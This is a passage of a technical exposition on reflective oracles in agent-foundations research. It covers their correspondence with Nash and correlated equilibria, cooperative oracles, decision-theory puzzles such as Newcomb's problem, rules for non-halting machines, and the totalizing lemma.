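Extra actions break one direction of the equivalence, although Fallenstein and colleagues write that the analysis does not substantially change. A reflective oracle still guarantees an equilibrium, but an equilibrium no longer guarantees that the oracle is right about every comparison. Suppose action 2 is the best, and the oracle wrongly ranks action 0 above action 1. The agent still chooses action 2, so it maximises expected utility even though the oracle isn't reflective on all comparisons.

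To obtain every equilibrium, the oracle must also be able to produce any mixture of equally good actions. Suppose actions 0, 1 and 2 are tied, and the equilibrium requires probabilities 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2. The oracle can select action 1 over action 0 with probability 3/5, then select action 2 over whichever action remains with probability 1/2. Action 0 is then chosen with probability 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, action 1 with probability 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10, and action 2 with probability 1/2.

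The same method works for any number of tied best actions, with target probabilities p₁, …, pₘ in the order in which the agent considers them. When the j-th comes up against an earlier one, the oracle should prefer it with probability

pⱼ / (p₁ + … + pⱼ).

If the denominator is 0, any answer works. With these answers, the j-th action survives all later comparisons with probability p₁ + … + pⱼ, because the factors for those comparisons cancel, so the agent plays it with probability pⱼ. Worse actions between the tied ones always lose, so they don't affect these probabilities.

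This is consistent with the earlier example in which no oracle could produce the behaviour halfway between two possible ones. In that example a player sent the same query twice, which tied the two answer probabilities together. An agent that compares its actions one by one never repeats a query in a run, so the oracle can set each probability separately.

### From a set of queries to a game

Theorem 5.1 turns a set of queries into a game whose equilibria contain correct answers to them. The set R = {(M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ)} must be finite and, for every possible oracle, both *closed*, meaning that its machines query the oracle only about pairs in R, and *bounded*, meaning that no machine in R makes more than some fixed number B of calls in a run. The earlier machine that keeps asking about a coin until it gets a 1 is not bounded. A program that picks a whole number at random and asks about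 the machine with that number can't belong to any finite closed set.

The game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each:

- There are n *main players*, one per query. The probability that main player i plays 1 is the probability xᵢ that the oracle answers 1 to (Mᵢ, pᵢ).
- Each main player has B *copy players*, which stand for separate, independent calls about the same query.
- Each copy player has one *auxiliary player*, whose payoffs force the copy to play 1 with the same probability as the main player.

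Main player i gets pᵢ for playing 0. Its expected payoff for playing 1 is the probability that Mᵢ returns 1 when the copy players' actions serve as the oracle's answers. If the copies are accurate, player i must play 1 when that probability is greater than pᵢ, must play 0 when it is less, and may mix when the two are equal. These are the conditions for the oracle to be reflective on (Mᵢ, pᵢ).

Since Mᵢ makes at most B calls, the probability that it returns 1 is a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ, and the payoff table contains one term for each term of the polynomial. For example, a machine that queries itself twice at threshold 1/2, and returns 0 if both answers are 1 and 1 otherwise, returns 1 with probability 1 − x². The game has five players, and the main player's payoff for playing 1 is 0 if both copies play 1, and 1 otherwise. As with the simple liar machine, only a tie is consistent, so 1 −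 x² = 1/2 and x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The oracle must answer this query with an irrational probability, even though the machine and its threshold involve only rational numbers. The same can happen with agents, because Nash's original paper contains three-player games with only irrational equilibria, as Daskalakis and colleagues note.

### How a copy player stays accurate

The copy player gets 1 if it chooses the same action as the auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 if its action matches the main player's and differs from the copy player's, and 0 otherwise. Lemma A.1 states that in every Nash equilibrium, the copy player and the main player play action 1 with the same probability.

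Let the main player play 1 with probability q and the copy player with probability p. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is q(1 − p) for playing 1 and (1 − q)p for playing 0. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

If p is less than q, the auxiliary player strictly prefers 1, so it always plays 1. The copy player matches it, so p = 1, which contradicts p being less than q. If p is greater than q, the auxiliary player always plays 0 and the copy player matches it, so p = 0, which is also a contradiction. Therefore p = q. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the lemma by treating q = 0, q = 1 and the values in between separately, but the subtraction covers all three cases.

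Daskalakis and colleagues had already built a copying game on the same principle, as one of several small games that do arithmetic with players' probabilities. Another compares two probabilities, x and y. It outputs 0 if x is smaller, 1 if x is larger, and any value from 0 to 1 if they are equal. They call this comparator brittle and remark that no game of this kind can give a fixed output at equality. A reflective oracle's answer is likewise unconstrained at ties.

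### The liar machine as a three-player game

For the liar machine L, which returns 1 − O(L, 1/2), the set R contains one query and L makes one call. The game therefore has one main player, one copy player and one auxiliary player. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. If it plays 1, it gets 1 when the copy plays 0 and nothing when the copy plays 1.

| Main plays | Copy plays | Auxiliary plays | Main's payoff | Copy's payoff | Auxiliary's payoff |
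|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By Lemma A.1, the main and copy players both play 1 with some probability q. The main player's expected payoff is then 1 − q from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0. These are the probability and the threshold in the query (L, 1/2), so q must be 1/2, as before. The copy player randomises only if it is indifferent, so the auxiliary player must also play each action with probability 1/2. This is the game's only equilibrium. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gets the same answer for L under a looser definition of the oracle.

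Translating a game into queries and back produces a different game. In Matching Pennies, each player's machine runs the world program twice, making two oracle calls about the opponent. With n = 2 and B = 2, Theorem 5.1 produces a game with ten players. The first main player, who represents the matching player, compares b with 1/2 instead of with 1 − b. The best reply is the same, so the two main players still play heads with probability 1/2.

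### Finding the answers

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that Theorem 5.1 makes it possible to find the oracle's answers by applying any algorithm for Nash equilibria to the game. It also proves that the answers exist, without using the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. They say the proof can be adapted to give a version of part (ii) of the existence theorem, but omit the details. One way to adapt it is to fix the answers outside R in advance and treat each call to them as a coin toss of known bias, so that R no longer needs to be closed.

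The games quickly become large. Ten queries with at most three calls each give 70 players and 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) combinations of actions. A full payoff table would be too large to write down, but the payoffs of each copy and auxiliary player depend on only three players and can be written compactly.

Equilibria can be hard to find even for games with short descriptions. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is complete for the complexity class PPAD, even if each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. An efficient method for this problem would also efficiently find approximate fixed points of continuous functions. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for the class FIXP, which covers exact fixed points of functions built from addition, multiplication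 and maximum. Since Theorem 4.1 turns games into queries, a general method for answering finite sets of queries would also solve these games.

Daskalakis and colleagues warn that an approximate equilibrium may not be close to any exact one. Likewise, a table of oracle answers that is wrong only about probabilities very near the threshold may still be very different from the table of every reflective oracle.

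### Many oracles for each equilibrium

For a fixed game, each reflective oracle produces one Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium comes from at least one reflective oracle, but many oracles can produce the same equilibrium. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so all of the uncountably many reflective oracles produce it. They differ in their answers to queries that have nothing to do with the game. jessicata's summary of the relation as a "one-to-one correspondence" in the 2015 forum digest is therefore too strong.

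The equilibria correspond one-to-one to the lists of n answer probabilities that are correct for the players' queries if each player has two actions, the queries are all different, and F does not call the oracle. This is because each probability is then a player's mixed strategy. With three actions, this correspondence can fail. If action 2 is strictly best and actions 0 and 1 are tied, the oracle can answer the comparison between 0 and 1 with any probability, but the agent plays action 2 regardless.

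The games of Theorem 5.1 can also have many equilibria for a single set of answers. For the echo machine, always answering 0 is consistent. In the corresponding three-player game, the main and copy players then always play 0, and the auxiliary player gets nothing whatever it does. It can play 0 with any probability from 1/2 to 1 without giving the copy player a reason to switch, and each of these probabilities gives an equilibrium with the same oracle answer.

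## Cached, correlated and cooperative answers

Jessica Taylor's first translation of oracle queries into a game, proposed in comments under Fallenstein's late-2014 post on oracle machines, had a single player for each query (M, p) and no copy players. Like a main player in Theorem 5.1, this player gets p for playing 0, and for playing 1 it gets the probability that M returns 1, but M takes its oracle answers directly from these players' actions. *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, Taylor's announcement of a draft paper with Fallenstein, traces the equivalence between oracles and Nash equilibria to this proposal.

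Each player takes only one action, so a program that sends the same query twice must get the same answer twice. Taylor accepted this and suggested that programs store, or *cache*, the oracle's answers. Caching changes what some programs do. For example, the earlier machine that queries itself twice forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 1/√2 if the calls are independent, but with probability 1/2 if they are cached, because it then behaves like the liar machine.

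The one-player game also goes wrong when a machine queries itself even once. The liar machine's player controls the answer that the machine reads. If the player plays 1, the machine returns 0 and the payoff is 0, while playing 0 gives a payoff of 1/2. The player therefore always plays 0, the machine always returns 1, and the oracle's answer is wrong. Copy players prevent this because the machine then reads the copy's action, which the main player can't change.

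### Fallenstein's objection to caching

Fallenstein liked having one player per query but thought caching would spoil the intended application, in which agents are computers in a world where the laws of physics allow devices that call the oracle. Suppose the matching player in Matching Pennies chooses a move with one oracle call. If answers are cached, the opponent can win every time by making the same call to learn the move and then playing the opposite.

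The matching player's machine doesn't detect the problem because it treats the opponent's move as fixed while it compares heads with tails. The only consistent answer is a fair coin flip, which the machine calculates will win half the time. A player who ignored the oracle and tossed a private coin would actually win half the time, so the oracle's advice is no longer optimal.

Taylor replied that answers need to repeat only within one program's run. The two players are different programs, so they can get different answers to the same query, and the opponent learns nothing about the actual move.

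The reply works for ordinary games in which the players' queries are all different. Each player's machine runs the world program twice, so it repeats its calls about the other players. With caching, the other players make the same moves in both runs, but the expected difference between the payoffs doesn't change. Different players' moves remain independent because they come from different queries.

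Caching fails when players share a query. In the earlier game, two players each get 1 if their actions differ, but they run the same program and so can only toss fair coins. Suppose a third player bets on the result and receives 1/2 for correctly betting that they match, or 1 for correctly betting that they differ. The two players run as separate programs, so they match half the time, and betting on a difference has an expected payoff of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for betting on a match. But the bettor's machine simulates both players in one run, where caching makes their answers identical, so it calculates that they always match and outputs the worse bet.

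If each run caches its answers, a program can behave differently alone than inside a simulation. Fallenstein models the entire world as one program, so all its calls would share a cache and the opponent in Matching Pennies would win after all. Taylor's reply preserves the result for separate players with different queries, but it no longer treats opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, which was the original aim. In the 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues kept independent calls and added the copy players.

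Fallenstein had also considered players who choose an answer probability x directly, but worried that changing x would change the oracle that M runs with. The liar machine has this problem. It returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so if its player gets x times that probability plus 1 − x times the threshold of 1/2, the total is x(1 − x) + (1 − x)/2. This is highest at x = 1/4, although the correct answer is 1/2.

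### Why an average of two oracles can be wrong

The set of reflective oracles is not convex, as the echo machine example showed. Convexity also fails in games, where averaging two oracles can destroy the players' coordination.

Suppose two players each get 1 if both play 1, 1/2 if both play 0, and nothing if they differ. If the other player plays 1 with probability b, playing 1 is worth b and playing 0 is worth (1 − b)/2. The player's machine therefore returns 1 with probability

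(b − (1 − b)/2 + 1)/2 = (3b + 1)/4,

which is above 1/2 when b is above 1/3. The table shows what happens when the oracle answers 1 to both players' queries with the same probability.

| Probability of answering 1 | Each machine returns 1 with probability | Consistent? | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | No | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

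The consistent pairs are (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1). The midpoint of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), which is not consistent, because each machine then returns 1 more than half the time and the oracle should always answer 1. Averaging two answer tables doesn't preserve the agreement between the players' answers in each table.

The gaps between consistent answers make it hard to say how a change in the game would change the oracle. If each player gets a bonus t, which may be negative, for playing 1, then playing 1 is better when b is above (1 − 2t)/3. Both players must play 0 if t is below −1, and both must play 1 if t is above 1/2. In between, both outcomes are possible, along with a mixed equilibrium in which the probability of playing 1 falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. No continuous function of t goes from "both play 0" at low t to "both play 1" at high t, so any rule that picks one reflective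 oracle for each t has to jump somewhere.

### Taylor's correlated oracles

Taylor later proposed an oracle whose possible versions do form a convex set. It randomises over complete lists of answers instead of randomising each answer separately.

The definition starts with a finite set of machines that provably halt. Each machine outputs a question of the form "which of these options has the highest expected value?" instead of calling the oracle. The value of each option can depend on the answers that other machines receive. An oracle is a list with one definite answer for each machine, and it is drawn from a distribution D. D is *reflective* if, for every answer that a machine has a positive chance of receiving, the option named in the answer has the highest expected value when D is conditioned on the machine receiving that answer.

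With Taylor's oracle, a machine's question may not depend on the answer it receives. Otherwise the machine could ask for whichever of 0 and 1 it doesn't receive. Given an answer of 0, the correct answer would be 1, and vice versa, so no distribution would be reflective. The ordinary oracle can answer the liar machine with a coin flip because its definition doesn't condition on the result of the flip. Taylor's oracle therefore does not include the ordinary one as a special case.

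To prove that a reflective distribution exists, Taylor first considers distributions in which all the answers are independent. The machines' answer probabilities determine which answers are correct, so one can assign each machine the set of all distributions over its correct answers. The finite-dimensional Kakutani theorem then gives a fixed point at which each machine receives only correct answers. Conditioning on a machine's own answer doesn't change which answers are correct, because the other answers are independent of it and the question doesn't depend on it.

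Convexity follows from how conditioning works. Suppose D₀ and D₁ are reflective and we mix them in any proportion. Conditioning the mixture on a machine receiving some answer gives a weighted average of D₀ and D₁, each conditioned on that same event. If only one of them gives that answer positive probability, it has all the weight. An option that has the highest expected value under both conditional distributions also has the highest under any weighted average of them, so the mixture is reflective.

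Each player's machine queries the oracle for the action with the highest expected payoff against the other players' answers, and the player takes the action the oracle returns. The reflective distributions are then the *correlated equilibria* of the game, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann. One can picture a mediator who draws a list of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

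In the earlier game, a mediator can toss one fair coin and tell both players to play 1 or both to play 0. A player told to play 1 obeys because they know the other will also play 1. The same is true for 0. Each player gets 3/4 on average, twice as much as when each tosses their own coin.

Correlation can also produce outcomes that no mixture of Nash equilibria can. In one version of the game of Chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The drivers' expected total is 28/3 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, and 9 in the other two. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability between "both swerve" and the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, then tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and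 so expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from going straight. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, and so gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving. Both drivers therefore do best by obeying if the other does, and their expected total is 10.

Correlated answers do not change the outcome of Matching Pennies. Let P(a, b) be the probability that the matching player is told a and the opponent is told b. A matching player told 1 obeys only if P(1, 1) ≥ P(1, 0), and an opponent told 0 obeys only if P(1, 0) ≥ P(0, 0). Obeying the other two instructions requires P(0, 0) ≥ P(0, 1) and P(0, 1) ≥ P(1, 1). Together these give P(1, 1) ≥ P(1, 0) ≥ P(0, 0) ≥ P(0, 1) ≥ P(1, 1), so all four probabilities are 1/4, as when both players toss fair coins. The opponent can't exploit the correlation by reading the matching player's answer, because each player acts only on its own answer.

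Correlated equilibria are also easier to find. They satisfy linear inequalities, and algorithms can find approximate ones in polynomial time. Taylor conjectured that the same is true of approximate reflective distributions for a finite set of questions.

In *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, Taylor proves that the set of reflective distributions satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem as the game's parameters vary. The set is non-empty and convex for each setting of the parameters, and a limit of reflective distributions is reflective for the limiting game. This holds because if the limiting distribution gives an answer with positive probability, nearby distributions give it with probabilities that stay away from zero. The distribution conditional on that answer therefore changes continuously, and an answer that was correct all along is still correct in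 the limit. In the game with the bonus t, the mediator can gradually move from "both play 0" to "both play 1" as t rises from −1 to 1/2. Taylor hoped that this would let players reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium.

### Selecting a cooperative oracle

A mediator's advice still won't make anyone cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is better whatever the other player does. *Reflective oracles and superationality*, which grew out of an exchange with Taylor, examined whether agents with reflective oracles could do better than a Nash equilibrium. Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon later developed *cooperative oracles*, which Garrabrant described in a series of posts in 2017. Players using these oracles can follow strategies other than maximising expected utility against fixed opponents, and when several outcomes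 are consistent with the players' strategies, the oracle selects a good one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in the series, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. If each player uses the oracle to match the other's probability of cooperating, every pair with p = q is consistent and gives each player an expected payoff of p. An ordinary reflective oracle might select mutual defection, but a cooperative oracle selects p = q = 1.

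The post on bargaining, *Cooperative Oracles*, describes this using *fair sets*. A player's fair set contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It must be defined by a rule that has a closed graph and assigns to every outcome a non-empty, convex set of acceptable responses by the player. An outcome is in the fair set if the player's part of it is one of the acceptable responses to that outcome. By Kakutani's theorem, at least one outcome is fair to everyone. The procedure selects a mutually fair outcome that is Pareto optimal among them, meaning that no other mutually fair outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. One way to find it is to maximise the first player's payoff over the mutually fair outcomes, then the next player's over the outcomes still tied, and so on.

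The players don't need to agree on what is fair. In one example, each thinks the ideal deal is to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give 1.1 to the player who proposes it and 0.8 to the other. For each unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, that player wants the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each player a payoff u with

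u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

so u = 23/30, or about 0.77. Each player cooperates 77% of the time. They lose about a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them, but they avoid a complete breakdown.

Other pairs of strategies fail to produce cooperation. If one player copies the other's probability of cooperating, while the other always aims slightly lower, the only consistent outcome is mutual defection, so no choice of oracle can help. The procedure can also leave the outcome undetermined. If one player always cooperates and considers that fair, the other player's probability of cooperating could be anything, and every value is Pareto optimal.

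### Players who only watch

Pareto optimality is too weak when the oracle has to serve all programs at once. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma could include a spectator who has no moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of the two players' payoffs. Any gain in the players' combined payoff is then a loss for the spectator, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including mutual defection.

The post on *stratified* Pareto optima, also titled *Cooperative Oracles*, deals with this by recording which players depend on which. One player depends on another if the other's action can affect its payoff or what it considers fair, directly or through other players. A change is a stratified improvement for a player if it makes that player better off, doesn't hurt anyone the player depends on, and alters only the actions of players who depend on that player. The two prisoners don't depend on the spectator,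 so moving from defection to cooperation counts as an improvement for them.

With finitely many players, an outcome that allows no such improvement always exists. One can find it by starting with a group of players who depend only on each other, selecting a Pareto optimal outcome for them, and holding it fixed while dealing with the players who depend on them.

This process may have nowhere to start if there are infinitely many players. Suppose there is one player for every integer, and each wants a high probability of playing 1. Player i must play 1 with half the probability that player i − 1 does, unless player i − 1 never plays 1, in which case player i can choose any probability. In any consistent outcome where somebody plays 1 with positive probability, there is a first such player, and an earlier player could have been first and played 1 for certain. The outcome in which nobody plays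 1 can be improved in the same way, so no outcome is optimal. The post therefore also accepts limits of stratified optima, which it calls *almost* stratified. The outcome in which nobody plays 1 qualifies, because it is the limit as the first player with a positive probability moves ever further back. A suitable outcome always exists under this weaker requirement.

A commenter under the post points out that dependency is all or nothing. If the spectator decides which prisoner receives an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility, everyone depends on everyone, the game is still zero-sum, and mutual defection counts as optimal again. The reply acknowledges the problem but gives no solution.

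### From outcomes back to oracles

These results are about players' strategies, so they had to be translated to apply to reflective oracles, which are tables of answers to all queries. Garrabrant later left the project, and a writer called Diffractor took on the translation. Diffractor stated that some reflective oracle is almost stratified optimal for all players, and exactly stratified optimal for any finite group that queries only its own members or other groups of this kind. Diffractor left the long proofs out of the write-up.

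Diffractor's theorem shows that every mutually fair outcome comes from some reflective oracle if there are finitely many players who always halt, query only each other, and have strategies that vary continuously with the others' probabilities. The continuity requirement excludes exact best replies, which jump from one action to another at a tie.

Agents who compare their actions one by one, as in the games of Theorem 4.1, don't need this requirement, since part (ii) of the existence theorem already provides an oracle for each of their equilibria. Other strategies that jump cause the difficulty. At a tie, a fair set needs the possible responses to form a convex set, but the player who sends a tied query twice can produce only a curve of responses as the oracle varies. One could fill in the missing responses by supposing that the player sometimes fails to halt and that the oracle supplies the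 rest of the player's behaviour. Diffractor considered this unrealistic for a player who always makes a move.

*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle selects. It extends the procedure from games with two players and two moves to larger games.

### When a decision changes the oracle

The agents of Theorem 4.1 hold everyone else's behaviour fixed when they compare their own actions, which makes them do poorly in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the prediction is fixed, taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets only $1,000.

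Taylor tried to use reflective oracles for *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it is used, including inside a predictor. Suppose the agent and the predictor each call the oracle on the agent's query (E, 1/2), where an answer of 1 means taking both boxes. Taylor redefined E to simulate the whole world twice. The answer to (E, 1/2) is always 1 in the first simulation and always 0 in the second, and all other answers stay the same. The agent gets $1,000 in the first and $1,000,000 in the second, so it takes one box. For the same reason, it cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself.

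This fails if the predictor gets the same information from a different query. Let A be the agent's program, which returns the answer to (E, 1/2), and suppose the predictor queries (A, 1/2) instead. The simulations change the answer about E but not the answer about A, so the agent concludes that its choice can't affect the prediction and takes both boxes. It also fails to cooperate with a program that is logically equivalent to itself but written differently.

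Taylor wanted an altered oracle that was still reflective, so that the change would carry through to all related queries. But such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a machine always returns 1, no reflective oracle can answer 0 about it at threshold 1/2.

Part (ii) of the existence theorem suggests a compromise. For any chosen answer to (E, 1/2), it guarantees an oracle that gives that answer and is correct about everything else. The oracle's answer about A changes along with its answer about E, so the agent would take one box. But many oracles fit that description, and the two chosen for comparison might also differ in unrelated ways, such as which equilibrium two strangers play in a coordination game. The agent would then attribute that difference to its own decision. E would also need access to these altered oracles, which the original oracle doesn't provide.

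Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* concerns evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks an action by the expected utility given that the agent takes it. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 but is certain that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 has probability zero, so the expected utility given that action is undefined. The agent could assign that action a low value and keep taking the $5.

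Any positive chance of taking the $10 would correct the estimate. Taylor therefore defines an oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities, and requires its distribution to be a limit of distributions in which every combination of answers has positive probability, or a mixture of such limits. Kakutani's theorem again shows that a suitable distribution exists, and the agent takes the $10 under every such distribution.

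Taylor found a flaw in the construction when the agent has three actions. The construction splits the agent into two parts that each choose between two actions. The first part either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In one equilibrium, the first part always passes control and the second always takes 1/2. In the nearby distributions, the first part is more likely to take 0 if the second would choose 1. This acts as a threat that keeps the payoff at 1/2, even though the probability of carrying it out is zero in the limit. Taylor called this a serious problem for sequential decisions and for games in which all players share the same payoff.

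### If the players have different oracles

Nearly all of these results assume that everyone uses the same oracle, or receives answers drawn from the same distribution. In the game where players get 1 each for matching on 1 and 1/2 each for matching on 0, suppose the first player's oracle answers 1 to both queries and the second player's answers 0 to both. Each oracle is reflective about programs that use it, but each player wrongly assumes that the other uses the same oracle. The first plays 1, the second plays 0, and both get nothing, although either would gain by switching.

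In Matching Pennies, separate oracles work as well as a shared one, because every reflective oracle makes both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. This holds for any game in which the players' queries have only one consistent set of answers. In other games, the shared oracle also selects an equilibrium.

Each player could have a separate oracle that must be right about programs that use the others. Wyeth and colleagues note that these oracles would then have to answer consistently about one another. Together they would amount to one large table of answers, so the players would still depend on a shared solution. Cooperative oracles also require someone to select the shared oracle for the quality of its outcomes. When several outcomes are Pareto optimal, as when two friends prefer different meeting places, the players coordinate only because they both receive the same arbitrary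 choice.

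## What the oracle says about machines that may not halt

The equilibrium results all concern machines that almost surely return 0 or 1, so they guarantee nothing for an agent whose model of the world might run forever. The agent also can't use the oracle to find out which models halt and discard the rest. As Benya_Fallenstein points out, a machine could then query the oracle about whether it will itself run forever, and do the opposite of the answer. A definition therefore needs a rule for machines that may not halt, and researchers have used three such rules.

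### Three rules

- The *always-0 rule* belongs to the version of late 2014. The oracle must be right about machines that almost surely return 0 or 1 whichever oracle they use. It answers 0 to every query about any other machine.
- The *basic rule* is the original definition from the main text of the 2015 paper. It covers only machines that almost surely return 0 or 1 with the oracle in use, and allows any answer about the rest.
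- The *two-sided rule* appears in the appendix of the same paper and covers every machine M. The oracle must answer 1 to (M, p) if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p.

Suppose a machine H returns 1 a quarter of the time, returns 0 a quarter of the time, and otherwise runs forever. The table shows how the oracle must answer queries about H.

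| Threshold p | Always-0 rule | Basic rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0 | Anything | 1 |
| From 1/4 to 3/4 | 0 | Anything | Anything |
| Above 3/4 | 0 | Anything | 0 |

The two-sided rule lets the oracle treat a missing output as either 0 or 1. H would return 1 a quarter of the time if every missing output were 0, and three quarters of the time if every one were 1. For thresholds between these two values, the oracle may give either answer.

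No oracle can answer correctly about every machine if running forever counts as not returning 1. Under that rule, the oracle would have to answer 0 about H at every threshold above 1/4, but the rule leads to a contradiction for other machines. Let S be a machine that repeats the query (S, 1/2) until it receives a 0, and then returns 1. If the oracle has any chance of answering 0, S almost surely returns 1, so the oracle should always answer 1. But if the oracle always answers 1, S runs forever, so the oracle should always answer 0.

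Under the two-sided rule, the oracle always answers 1 and S runs forever. This is consistent because the rule allows any answer about a machine that runs forever. The basic rule also leads to the answer 1. The always-0 rule requires the answer 0, because S would run forever with some oracles. But S then immediately returns 1, which makes the answer wrong. So no oracle can satisfy both the always-0 rule and either of the other two.

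Requiring machines to halt under every oracle made the first existence proof easier. For such a machine, the probability of returning 1 varies continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities. For any margin of error, there is a number of steps within which the machine halts, except with probability below that margin. It can send only finitely many different queries in that many steps, so small changes to the answer probabilities for those queries barely affect its probability of returning 1. The fixed-point argument therefore needs only one table of answer probabilities, not a second table for the machines' outputs. Like the earlier machine W, the stubborn machine breaks this continuity, because its output probability jumps when the oracle's chance of ending the loop falls to zero.

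Fallenstein also wanted the zeros because a program could use them to screen out world models that might not halt, which gives the oracle extra computing power. In January 2015, after a discussion with Christiano, Fallenstein dropped the halting requirement and let the oracle fill in the missing output.

### When the choice of rule matters for games

The three rules agree about any machine that almost surely returns 0 or 1 under every oracle. For such a machine, the probabilities of returning 0 and 1 sum to 1, so the probability of returning 0 is greater than 1 − p exactly when the probability of returning 1 is less than p. All three rules therefore reduce to the two conditions of the original definition.

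If the world program F halts under every oracle, the players' machines in Theorem 4.1 are of this kind, because each agent makes one oracle call and then halts. This includes every game in which F just returns the list of actions. In these games the agents play a Nash equilibrium under any of the three rules.

The rules can differ if F halts only with some oracles. Suppose F runs the stubborn machine S and, once S returns, gives an agent a payoff of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. With an always-0 oracle, S returns immediately, so action 1 is better. But the agent's comparison machine runs F, so it would run forever with some other oracle. The always-0 oracle therefore answers 0 about it, and the agent takes action 0 and gets 0. The basic rule would require the oracle to be right about any comparison machine that halts with the oracle in use.

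### Step and general oracles

A *general reflective oracle* is any oracle that satisfies the two-sided rule. A *step reflective oracle* also has a single cutoff q for each machine M, with

P(M returns 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M returns 0).

It answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above q, and may randomise only at q itself.

Every step oracle is a general oracle. If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then q is greater than p and the answer is 1. If M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then q is less than p and the answer is 0.

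The converse is false. When asked about H, a general oracle could toss a fair coin at every threshold from 1/4 to 3/4. It could also answer 0 from 1/4 to 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, which would imply that H returns 1 with probability at most 1/4 and also at least 3/4. For a machine that almost surely returns 0 or 1, there is no range of thresholds where the oracle can choose its answers freely, so the two definitions coincide.

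Wyeth and colleagues, who introduced the term "step reflective oracle", are only partly right to credit the stricter definition to the 2015 paper and the looser one to Leike and colleagues. The inequalities in Fallenstein and colleagues' appendix match those in Leike and colleagues' definition, apart from the input that the later machines take, and they allow any answers in the gap. But the existence proof gives each machine a single number, eval(M), as its cutoff, so the proof produces a step oracle.

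Both ideas are older than the paper. In a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's first post in November 2014, Christiano proposed an oracle that takes a machine M and a whole number n and returns a possibly random fraction within 1/n of the interval from P(M returns 1) to 1 − P(M returns 0). Like a general oracle, it doesn't have to settle on one point in the interval. The multi-bit post of January 2015 and *single bit reflective oracles are enough* use step oracles instead. The first gives every machine one fixed, completed distribution, and the second describes the missing output as following an "arbitrary but fixed" distribution. *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria* credits the variant in its draft paper to a comment by Christiano.

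Even a step oracle can give closely related machines different cutoffs. Let J be a machine that runs forever without making any queries, and let J′ be a machine that runs J and returns whatever it returns. A reflective oracle can give J a cutoff of 0 and J′ a cutoff of 1, because neither machine ever returns anything. Leike and colleagues write that a reflective oracle completes a machine and the machines that run it in the same way, but their definition does not guarantee this. The eval table in the 2015 proof has a limited version of this property, because it ties each machine's entry to those of its possible next states, but the definition of a step oracle keeps only the cutoffs and their bounds.

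### The totalizing lemma

A program can remove the gap itself. Sam Eisenstat's *totalizing lemma* turns any machine M into a machine τM that almost surely halts and returns each bit at least as often as M does. Fallenstein had used nearly the same procedure in late 2014 to protect programs against oracles that answer wrongly.

The machine τM never runs M. It keeps an interval of numbers, initially from 0 to 1, and repeats these steps:

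1. Query the oracle about M at the midpoint of the interval.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, return the oracle's answer and halt.
3. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0.

With any general oracle, the lemma guarantees that

- τM almost surely returns 0 or 1,
- P(τM returns 1) ≥ P(M returns 1), and
- P(τM returns 0) ≥ P(M returns 0).

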